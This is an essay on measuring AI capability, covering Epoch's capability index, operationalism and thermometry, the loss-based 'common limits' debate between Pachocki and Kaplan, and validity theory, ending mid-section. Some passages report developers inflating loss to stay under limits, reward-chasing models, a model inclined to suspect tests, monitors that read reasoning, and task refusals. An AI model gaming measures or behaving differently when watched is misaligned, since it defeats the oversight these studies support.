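They estimated all of these together by least squares. A computer started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty discouraged extreme values. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. These definitions depend on each other, but they can be solved together, like a pair of simultaneous equations.

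This method works only if some models have taken more than one of the benchmarks. Suppose that model P took only benchmark X, model Q took only benchmark Y, both scored 50%, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. We can't yet tell which model is better. Now suppose that model R took both benchmarks and scored 88% on X and 27% on Y. R's capability is then 2 units above X's difficulty and 1 unit below Y's, so Y is 3 units harder than X. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so Q is 3 units more capable than P.

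Without R, we could move Q and Y up or down together by any amount and predict the same scores. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so a single shared model is not enough. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and found that a looser rule gave more models implausibly high or low capability estimates.

Very hard benchmarks cause a related problem. When nearly all models score close to 0%, the scores give little information about how much better a model would have to be to do well. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

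Developers choose which results to publish and may leave out the bad ones, so the gaps in the table are not random. Epoch replies that it also runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which are published even when a model does badly. This reduces the bias, but the index still uses developers' reports, especially for older benchmarks.

### Unit and zero are conventions

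In the worked example, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, and the benchmark had a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3. If we double the capability and the difficulty and halve the slope, the formula gives 1.5 × (5.3 − 4.0) = 1.95, the same as before. If we instead add 10 to both capability and difficulty, the gap between them is still 0.65. Either change leaves every predicted score the same if we apply it to all models and benchmarks.

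Benchmark results therefore can't show that one choice of unit or zero is correct. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A capability of 0 means a predicted score of 50% on WinoGrande, not an absence of capability. The unit and zero are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius, so this is an interval scale if the S-shaped curve is the right link between capability and scores.

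The public index instead fixes its scale with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper's units, these models are at 1.81 and 2.65, so 0.84 units become 20 points and one unit becomes about 24. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 becomes 125, close to the 126 it had in Epoch's data of September 2026, although Epoch had added many models and results by then.

### What the fitted number predicts

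Ho and colleagues say the ranking broadly matches what people find when they use the models. For example, GPT-5 ranks above OpenAI's earlier o3. But ordering the models by release date would also put GPT-5 above o3, and Ho and colleagues describe people's intuitions about AI models as often vague.

Better evidence comes from the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability score and a time horizon, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of them, and checked the line on the rest. They report an R² of 0.85, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave 0.75,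 and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Six benchmarks did better than the capability index, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, and a high R² is easier to get with so few.

METR's tasks are not among the 38 benchmarks used to build the index, so the index was predicting results from outside its own data. But capability and time horizon both rose with release date, and any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years are strongly correlated. A more demanding test would compare models released at about the same time to see whether those with higher index values also have longer time horizons.

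The formula also fits most individual benchmarks. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. A typical prediction missed by about 10 percentage points. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% gave an almost identical fit.

If one trait lies behind all the scores, different selections of benchmarks should give similar results. Ho and colleagues refitted their statistical model 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. The median estimate of the leading models' rise in capability was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 using the full set, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. However, they say the full set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and random selections from it will usually lean the same way.

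Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher, or about a fifth of a year's progress, on benchmarks for which at least one major developer had published results than on benchmarks for which none had. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about ten benchmarks in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect of developers training models to do well on the benchmarks they report.

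None of this shows that capability causes the scores, as the realist reading requires. Experiments could help, because developers can change one thing about a model and keep the rest the same. The closest evidence in the paper comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation, the models share their training methods and data but differ in the amount of computation used to train them. On average, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of about 0.39 units. More computation evidently improves performance on many tests, but it could do so by raising one general ability or by improving many separate skills, and the index would rise either way.

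### Where one number is not enough

The formula predicts that a model with a higher capability does better on every benchmark, but Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions. On SWE-Bench Verified, in which models fix problems in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, in which models identify the country shown in an image, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

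In an older set of index values published by Epoch AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 both had a value of 138.07, so the formula predicts the same score for both models on any given benchmark. But on a set of competition mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% and Grok 3 scored 56%.

That version of the index listed each setting of a model separately. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reason at length before answering, its mathematics score rose to 78% and its index value rose to 142.50. The trained model was the same, so a realist would have to say whether the trait belongs to the model alone or to the model together with its settings. Epoch's more recent table gives one value per model.

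Ho and colleagues' central assumption is that a single number cleanly captures capability. They write that this "is of course not the case", but they adopted the assumption to see whether the simplest approach would be informative. This fits the summary reading. Epoch describes the ECI in terms closer to the realist reading, as an index designed to capture "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks".

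The two statements are compatible if a general ability exists alongside more specific skills, just as a person can be very fit and still swim badly. But in that case C measures the general ability only if the specific skills roughly cancel out across the benchmarks, which depends on the benchmarks Epoch includes. Epoch says a highly specialised model may get a low index value even if it is very capable within its field.

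Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate a model's capability from its scores in one field. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra has 166 on the general index, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. It therefore does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 170. The 6-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. The field indices cannot show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software engineering, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index.

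### Current scores and what a point is worth

In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Epoch AI had calculated in September that the record had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the record had risen by 6 points a year. The 14-point trend predicted a record of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is near the top of that interval.

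How much one index point adds to a benchmark score depends on the benchmark and on the model's current score. For a model that scores about 50%, one more point adds about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. For a model that scores 99%, it adds almost nothing on either. According to Epoch, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would multiply the time horizon by about seven each year. Epoch notes that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index.

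Ho and colleagues also used their scale to test whether the pace of progress had changed. They found that the leading models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. But when they tried the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, they still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The method also relies on equal steps in C being equal gains in capability, which a good fit to the scores does not establish.

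### The change of method in 2026

In 2026 Epoch kept the formula but replaced least squares with a Bayesian method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch switched because the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Least squares gives one best value for each capability, and Epoch used to estimate the uncertainty of that value by refitting the index to many random resamples of the data. The Bayesian method gives a range of plausible values, each with a probability. Epoch reports their mean and an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the capability. This probability assumes that the formula is right, so it does not account for the possibility that one number cannot describe a model.

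The two anchor models have no intervals because their values are fixed by definition, and all other models are measured relative to them. The values of models far from the anchors are harder to estimate precisely. In the September data, which still used the older method, Claude Fable 5 had a value of 162, with an interval from 159 to 166. LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, had a value of 96, with an interval from 86 to 103.

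The new method also lets the amount of noise differ between benchmarks and shrink near 0% and 100%, where there is less room for scores to vary. The probability distribution it uses for this does not allow scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch records a perfect score as 99.9% and a zero as 0.1%. Epoch also now requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the choice to record perfect scores as 99.9% affects the results. Epoch does not appear to have published a reply. Under the formula, a predicted score of 99% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 corresponds to a capability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% to 33 points above. Least squares gives almost the same result whether a perfect score is recorded as 99% or 99.9%, because the two differ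 by less than one percentage point. But the new method uses the logarithm of the distance from 100%, so recording 99.9% instead of 99% can noticeably raise the estimated capability. A perfect score gives no reason to prefer 99.9% to 99% or 99.99%.

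## The view that the measuring procedure defines the quantity

Epoch AI's estimate of a model's capability depends on whether it records a perfect score as 99% or 99.9%. Someone who thinks capability exists independently of the index will ask which choice gives the more accurate estimate. An operationalist will say that the two choices define slightly different quantities, and that Epoch only needs to state which one it is reporting.

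The American physicist Percy Bridgman gave the classic statement of this view in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Bridgman wrote that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, knowing what "length" means is knowing how to measure a length.

Bridgman was responding to Einstein. Physicists had taken the meaning of simultaneity for granted until Einstein asked how anyone would determine whether two distant events happened at the same time. He showed that observers in relative motion can follow the same procedure and get different answers. Bridgman hoped to spare physics another such surprise by tying every concept to a procedure. He also faced the problem in his own laboratory, which produced pressures so high that existing gauges stopped working and someone had to decide what "pressure" meant in that range.

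Taken strictly, the rule means that length measured with a rod and length measured by surveying with light are two different concepts. Bridgman allowed both to be called "length" as long as their measurements agreed within experimental error wherever both procedures could be used, but he warned that the agreement might not hold elsewhere.

The view appeals to people who study the mind because it lets them start work without first agreeing on what the mind is. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests test. Under such a definition, two laboratories that follow the same instructions can check each other's results. The view also removes some disputes about AI. Claude Fable 5.1 has two scores on SRE Bench, one with help from fallback models and one without, and there is no need to decide which is right because each procedure defines its own quantity.

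### Too many quantities and no mistakes

The first classic objection is that this view creates a new quantity for every measuring procedure. Suppose we mark 0 and 100 on a mercury thermometer, an alcohol thermometer and a water thermometer, using the same ice and steam. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. By Bridgman's rule we have three kinds of temperature, and another liquid would give us a fourth.

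Each capability index would likewise define its own quantity. Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, called AECI. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives Claude Fable 5.2 an AECI of 179.4, while Epoch gives it an ECI of 174, and these would be values of two different capabilities. Epoch would also have started measuring a new quantity when it changed its statistical method in 2026, and again each time it added a benchmark, so a graph of progress across these changes would connect points from different scales.

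The second, more serious objection is that this view rules out both mistaken measurements and better instruments. If temperature just means the reading of a mercury thermometer, then no mercury thermometer can be wrong, and no new instrument can improve on it, because the new one would measure something else. People who fix benchmarks plainly think otherwise. Hu and colleagues, for example, treated the wrong reference answers they found in GPQA as errors. A strict operationalist would have to say that the faulty answer key defined one ability and the corrected key defines another.

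An operationalist can reply that one procedure may still be more useful than another, for example because its results are steadier or predict more. That is fair, but it means we need more than a definition to choose a procedure.

### How thermometers corrected one another

The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang shows in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how people improved thermometers without knowing the true temperature in advance. They started with a circular problem. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, you have to compare its volume with the temperature at several points, but measuring the temperature requires the thermometer you are checking.

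People first judged temperature by the bodily sense of hot and cold, which is crude but gets large differences right. They came to trust tubes of liquid that rose and fell with warmth because the tubes agreed with that sense well enough. The tubes were also more consistent. The same bowl of water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one, while the liquid in the tube stays at one level. So people began to trust the tube over their own sense when the two disagreed.

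Thermometer makers then needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. They tried melting butter and the air in deep cellars before most of them settled on freezing and boiling water. Investigators using thermometers marked at the boiling point then discovered that the boiling point was less fixed than they had supposed. Water boils at a slightly higher temperature in glass than in metal, and the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc heated water without dissolved air past 110 °C before it boiled. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society in London recommended holding the thermometer in the steam, whose temperature varied less than the water's.

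In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to judge the rival thermometer fluids without assuming any theory of heat. If a type of thermometer shows temperature correctly, two instruments of that type should agree at every temperature, not only at the points where their makers calibrated them. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed with each other even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities. This gave a reason to prefer air, though it did not prove that air expands evenly.

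William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) later used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule then estimated how far real gas thermometers departed from the new definition. The departures were small, so the earlier work remained a good approximation.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, people provisionally define temperature by one procedure, then use that procedure to build another that corrects it. This keeps much of what Bridgman wanted, since every stage has a definite procedure that others can repeat. It also answers both objections. Several procedures can measure the same quantity if each largely preserves the results of the one before, and a procedure can be mistaken because its readings may contradict each other or those of a better successor.

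### What AI has in place of ice and steam

AI evaluation has been through the first of these stages. People formed impressions of which models were better, then developed benchmarks and indices that broadly matched those impressions, and now trust these measures over their impressions in particular cases. The ECI has two fixed points, its anchor models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They are weaker fixed points than ice and steam, because anyone can freeze water, but outsiders can use those two models only through services that their owners can shut down. An open-weight model would be a better fixed point, because anyone could download and run it, and the file would be the same in every laboratory and in fifty years' time.

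Thermometry had two other advantages. Water freezes the same way however much instrument makers study it, whereas AI developers change their models in response to popular benchmarks. Thomson also had a theory of heat to work from. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization", meaning a theory of how a model will apply what it has learned to new situations. Without one, nobody can define capability independently of particular tests in the way Thomson defined temperature independently of particular fluids.

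### Loss, a quantity with an exact procedure

One number in AI comes close to meeting Bridgman's standard. Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of a text that it did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We show the model the text up to each word, look up the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next, take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and average the results. (Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Here each word is one token.)

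Suppose that after "I" the model gives "really" a probability of 0.05, then "like" 0.5, and then "chocolate" 0.04. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.996, 0.693 and 3.219. Their average, 2.303, is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which gives 10 here. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. If a second model gives "chocolate" 0.32 and matches the first on the other two words, its loss is 1.609 and its perplexity is 5.

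Loss measures prediction error on a ratio scale. A loss of zero means that the model predicted every token correctly with certainty, and switching from natural logarithms to base 2 only changes the unit. The second model has half the perplexity of the first and 70% of its loss, but the procedure doesn't justify calling it twice as capable, or 1.4 times, or any other multiple. That would require a further link between prediction and capability.

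### Pachocki's case for common limits

In November 2026, Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that such a link exists. In Pachocki's view, the many techniques developers use to build AI systems mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data. Compressing and predicting are equivalent, because a good code gives short labels to likely text. The first model above gave the last three words of the sentence a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, so it could store them in about 10 bits. The second gave them 1 in 125, which takes about 7 bits. A model that can compress all kinds of text must have learned a great deal about what the text describes.

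Pachocki therefore wants developers to use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal in which each laboratory would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Since lower loss is better, a limit on loss would be a minimum.

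According to 凤凰网, Pachocki gives practical reasons for choosing loss. It sums up broad ability in one number and saturates less easily than benchmarks. It may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, during which some of the risky behaviour may appear.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of its own program code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these values. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 0.761, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct next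 token rose from about 40% to 47%. An unreleased OpenAI model reaches a loss of 0.732, or 48%.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the shape of this curve. One worry is that newer models train on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their general progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts Ord's explanation but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. Nobody outside the company can settle this by repeating the measurement, because the code is private. So although the published values come from a definite procedure, they lack the public reproducibility that makes such procedures attractive.

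### Lower loss with more wrong answers

Raschka says that loss still correlates surprisingly well with how good models seem in practice. The correlation has exceptions even in very simple cases. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) that choosing the model with the lowest perplexity can mean choosing the less accurate one.

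They consider questions with two possible answers and a model that is always equally confident in the answer it picks. If its accuracy is a and its confidence is c, its loss is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

A model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a loss of 0.611. Another model that is right 80% of the time but always 99% confident has a loss of 0.929. The second model answers more questions correctly but has a higher loss, because its loss on each wrong answer is 4.6. If it lowered its confidence to 80% and kept the same answers, its loss would drop to 0.500.

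Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants to know. Loss combines correctness with well-judged confidence, while most benchmarks count only correctness. A weather forecaster who is 99% sure every day but wrong one day in five is a bad forecaster and would have a high loss, although a student with the same habits would come top in a multiple-choice exam.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that averaging can hide mistakes when a model copies a string of zeros and ones. For a broad class of models of the usual design, if a model can confidently copy some string at any length, then at every large enough length there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same loss. For example, a model copying a thousand-bit string might be practically certain of the first 999 bits, and right about them, but give the true final bit a probability of only 0.001. The copy is wrong, but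 the mistake adds only 0.007 to the average loss. An experiment with Google's Gemma 3 4B compared a string of all zeros with one that was all zeros except for a final 1, and showed the predicted pattern with some noise.

The proofs show that such cases must exist, but not how common they are. Pachocki's claim concerns the broad trend over many models and much larger differences in training. When Veličković and colleagues followed one small model through training on a different task, they found that bad choices arose mainly when the test data differed in kind from the training data. This is a reason to be cautious about any shared test text, because it will resemble some companies' training data more than others'.

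### Why two companies' values don't compare

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. According to 凤凰网, it runs from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, with an internal model at 0.225. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is much higher, at 0.761, but the figures aren't directly comparable because each company measured loss on its own code, and some code is far more predictable than other code. For example, any model can easily predict a file full of near-identical lines.

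The average loss also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. The first model in the chocolate example gave three tokens a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, for a loss of 2.303. If another model divides the same words into six tokens and gives them the same combined probability, its loss is 1.151, because the average is taken over twice as many tokens. The second model appears to have half the error, although both predict the sentence equally well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

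oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, relays that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Even that needs care. Cutting text into twice as many tokens halves the slope along with the loss. What survives is how many times steeper a curve has become. On that comparison, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

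Companies could solve the token problem by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Agreeing on a text is harder. Models may have trained on a public text, which can make their loss misleadingly low, but outsiders can't check results on a private one. Freshly written text avoids both problems for a while, but then each year's loss is measured on a different text, and Bridgman would count it as a different quantity.

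Regnault's test can help here. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, computed loss for 19 open-weight models on three collections of text (web pages, code and a miscellany), all written after the models' training data ended. Results on the three collections correlated strongly, though results on single datasets sometimes agreed less well. So for these models, measured predictive power is not just a product of the text chosen for the test. This also lessens the worry about testing on code, although it cannot rule out a fault in OpenAI's small private sample.

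### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The first objection to basing a limit on loss is that it does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, because developers measure it before that stage. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's capability index. 凤凰网 reports these values, and oaoage's table matches them for the first four models.

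| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index, about a year's progress at the recent rate. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss, 0.279, but their index values are 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

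These figures show that loss describes the model after pretraining, while the public is affected by the finished system. They don't show that anyone measured loss badly. Over a long enough period, loss falls as the index rises, and GPT-6.2 Astra has both the lowest loss in the table and the highest index value. But Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of rapid progress by almost any other measure.

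In 2026 the measures disagreed in the opposite direction. Loss began to fall several times faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching acceleration. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggested in a preliminary note that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written-out reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves, and the balance between it and progress in reducing loss may have shifted. If so, loss and the indices track different things that usually rise together, and Bridgman's advice to give them separate names looks sensible.

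Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make a model's loss higher than it needs to be. 凤凰网 lists several ways, including changes to the final phase of training, extra training objectives, and test text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to make the finished product worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, no matter how capable it is. Customers don't pay for low loss, so raising a model's loss would do little harm to a company under a limit. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

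Thermometry offers no guidance on measuring something when there is an incentive to distort the result, because the objects it measures gain nothing from a particular reading. A laboratory that tracks its models' loss for its own research has no reason to distort the number. Once the same number is used to decide whether the laboratory may continue, its earlier reliability is weaker evidence that it can be trusted.

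Kaplan's third objection is that if a limit stopped companies from lowering loss any further, they would train smaller base models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. As evidence, Kaplan gives misbehaviour scores from an automated audit of four recent Claude models. From the smallest base model to the largest, the scores are 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models, and Kaplan concedes that the one with the best score, Fable 5.2, was also the most inclined to suspect a test.

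Pachocki has the opposite worry. OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out, and *An Alien Mind* says that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. A limit on loss would restrain that improvement. Kaplan accepts the point but expects monitoring models to improve too. The two companies could agree completely on the loss curves and still disagree about this.

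Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability indices, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's proposal already refers to "other measurements", so their positions are closer than the exchange might suggest, and the remaining question is how much to rely on loss.

### How much progress a limit would leave

Ivanov mainly aimed to quantify Kaplan's first objection by estimating how fast models would keep improving by other means if loss stopped falling.

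The 19 models, all reasoning models, came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI value from its base model's loss and its release date. In the fitted formula, a model released a year later than another with the same loss scores 6.9 points higher, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. The first figure is 52% of the second, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

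If the same held for the leading companies, freezing loss would roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov says this is the most a limit could achieve, because companies would move staff and computers to methods it still allowed. Ivanov is also unsure whether results from open-weight models apply to closed ones.

The estimate also depends on the index. If developers got better over those 18 months at preparing models for the benchmarks in the ECI, the effect attributed to release date would include that improvement, and part of the 6.9 points would come from better test preparation. "Half as fast" is also meaningful only if index points are equal steps. An operationalist can say exactly what Ivanov did, and can repeat it with the published code, but has no other quantity to use to check whether half the points are half the progress.

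### A threshold that anyone can check

American law already contains a limit that fits Bridgman's view. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training as a threshold for extra duties on AI developers. Applying the threshold requires no theory of capability. Two auditors who count operations in the same way will get the same result, and a company can work out in advance whether its next model will exceed the threshold. A limit on loss could offer the same certainty if developers agreed on a text, a way of counting and when in training to measure.

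The number of operations used in training has been a poor guide to which models are most capable. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less. Kaplan explains that better algorithms have improved recent models more than larger training runs have, and considers loss a much better indicator of capability than total computation.

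Legislators chose 10²⁶ operations as a proxy for the models most likely to cause serious harm. A strict operationalist could reply that the threshold was never defined as a measure of capability and works exactly as defined, but that does not show whether it covers the models legislators wanted to reach. Since June 2026 Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, and a more accurate count of operations would not help anyone decide whether to grant that request.

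## The view that validity belongs to the claim drawn from a score

Two auditors can agree on exactly how many operations went into training a model and still not know whether the model is dangerous. Anyone who treats even an accurate count as a sign of danger is making a further claim, which needs its own evidence. Validity theorists, most of whom work on educational and psychological tests, apply this reasoning to all scores.

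Psychologists used to call an intelligence test valid if its scores correlated with some outside outcome, such as school grades. The current American professional standards, quoted in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), instead define validity as how well theory and evidence support a given interpretation of the scores for a given purpose. On this definition, the question "Is this benchmark valid?" is incomplete because it leaves out the interpretation and the purpose.

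### Cronbach and Meehl's network of laws

Sometimes nobody needs to know what trait a test measures. A company that wants a model to sort invoices can try it on a random sample of past invoices, because that is the task the company cares about. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed the harder case of a property that no single task or outcome fully defines.

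In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but ambitious students might also sweat at such news, so it could be measuring ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should strike their friends as tense, and a painful electric shock should disrupt their thinking more than other people's. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to career aims. The results support the anxiety interpretation, because scores correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with disruption by shocks, but hardly at all with career aims.

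Cronbach and Meehl call the system of such laws a nomological network. The laws may connect observations with each other, constructs with observations, or constructs with each other, but some must involve things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so people who accept different networks can disagree about a test even if they agree on all the data. Suppose Ann uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks, while Ben also counts hidden resentment. The same evidence may convince Ben that a test measures aggressiveness and convince Ann that it doesn't.

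Some of their checks apply directly to AI. A test may still be a good measure of intellectual ability if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but it is a poor one if coaching improves only the scores. Evaluators can make the same comparison for a model whose developer trained it on problems resembling a benchmark. They can also read the model's working. If most of its mistakes on a mathematics test come from misreading the questions, a low score is weak evidence that it is bad at mathematics.

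Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid an interpretation of a score is instead of just passing or failing it. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on laboratory puzzles that call for creativity, we can tentatively attribute at least 36% of that variation to creativity, which puts creativity's share between 36% and 84%.

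### Messick and Kane on validation as argument

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, combined these ideas in a single theory of validity, which he set out most fully in 1989. In his theory, a test can mislead by leaving out part of the construct or by measuring something outside it. For example, if a child writes nothing during a spelling dictation, we can report that the child failed to spell the words. To conclude that the child can't spell them, we must also rule out deafness, inattention and lack of interest. The same caution applies to AI models that refuse tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's low score on SRE Bench without fallback models shows that it failed many tasks, but not that it couldn't do them.

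Messick also separated whether a test measures a trait well from whether people should use it for a particular purpose. Using even an accurate test can do harm, and Messick counted such consequences as part of validity.

This theory was difficult to apply, and from the 1990s Michael Kane developed a more practical procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score writes out the reasoning from the test performance to the final decision. Each inference starts from the conclusion of the one before and rests on assumptions that others can check. Kane treats most of these inferences as presumptive, which means they hold unless something defeats them. If one fails, the final claim loses its support, although the earlier conclusions may still hold.

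### Borsboom's causal account

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects this whole approach. It gives a realist definition, on which a test is valid if the attribute exists and causes the differences in scores. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) expresses the same idea by calling a test valid if and only if the sentence "Scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true.

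Evidence may persuade us that a test is valid, but it can't make the test valid. As Truong and Koyejo explain, a test can be invalid despite strong evidence for its validity, or valid with little evidence for it. The consequences of using a test don't affect its validity either. A thermometer measures temperature even if somebody uses it in a cruel experiment.

Borsboom's account has the advantage of separating measurement from policy. Cizek makes a related complaint in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, that "validity" now refers to two incompatible concerns, what a score means and what people should do with it. But Borsboom's causal account gives little help to an employer who must decide whether to use a model before researchers can establish that mathematical ability exists inside it. With Kane's procedure, the employer at least knows what to check. Someone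 who accepts Borsboom's definition can still use the procedure, as long as they don't call the result a measurement until they have shown that the ability causes the score.

### A worked validity argument

Suppose a grader marks 450 of a model's 500 answers on a mathematics benchmark as correct, and an engineering firm concludes from this 90% score that the model can be trusted with engineering calculations. Following Kane, we can break the firm's reasoning into four steps.

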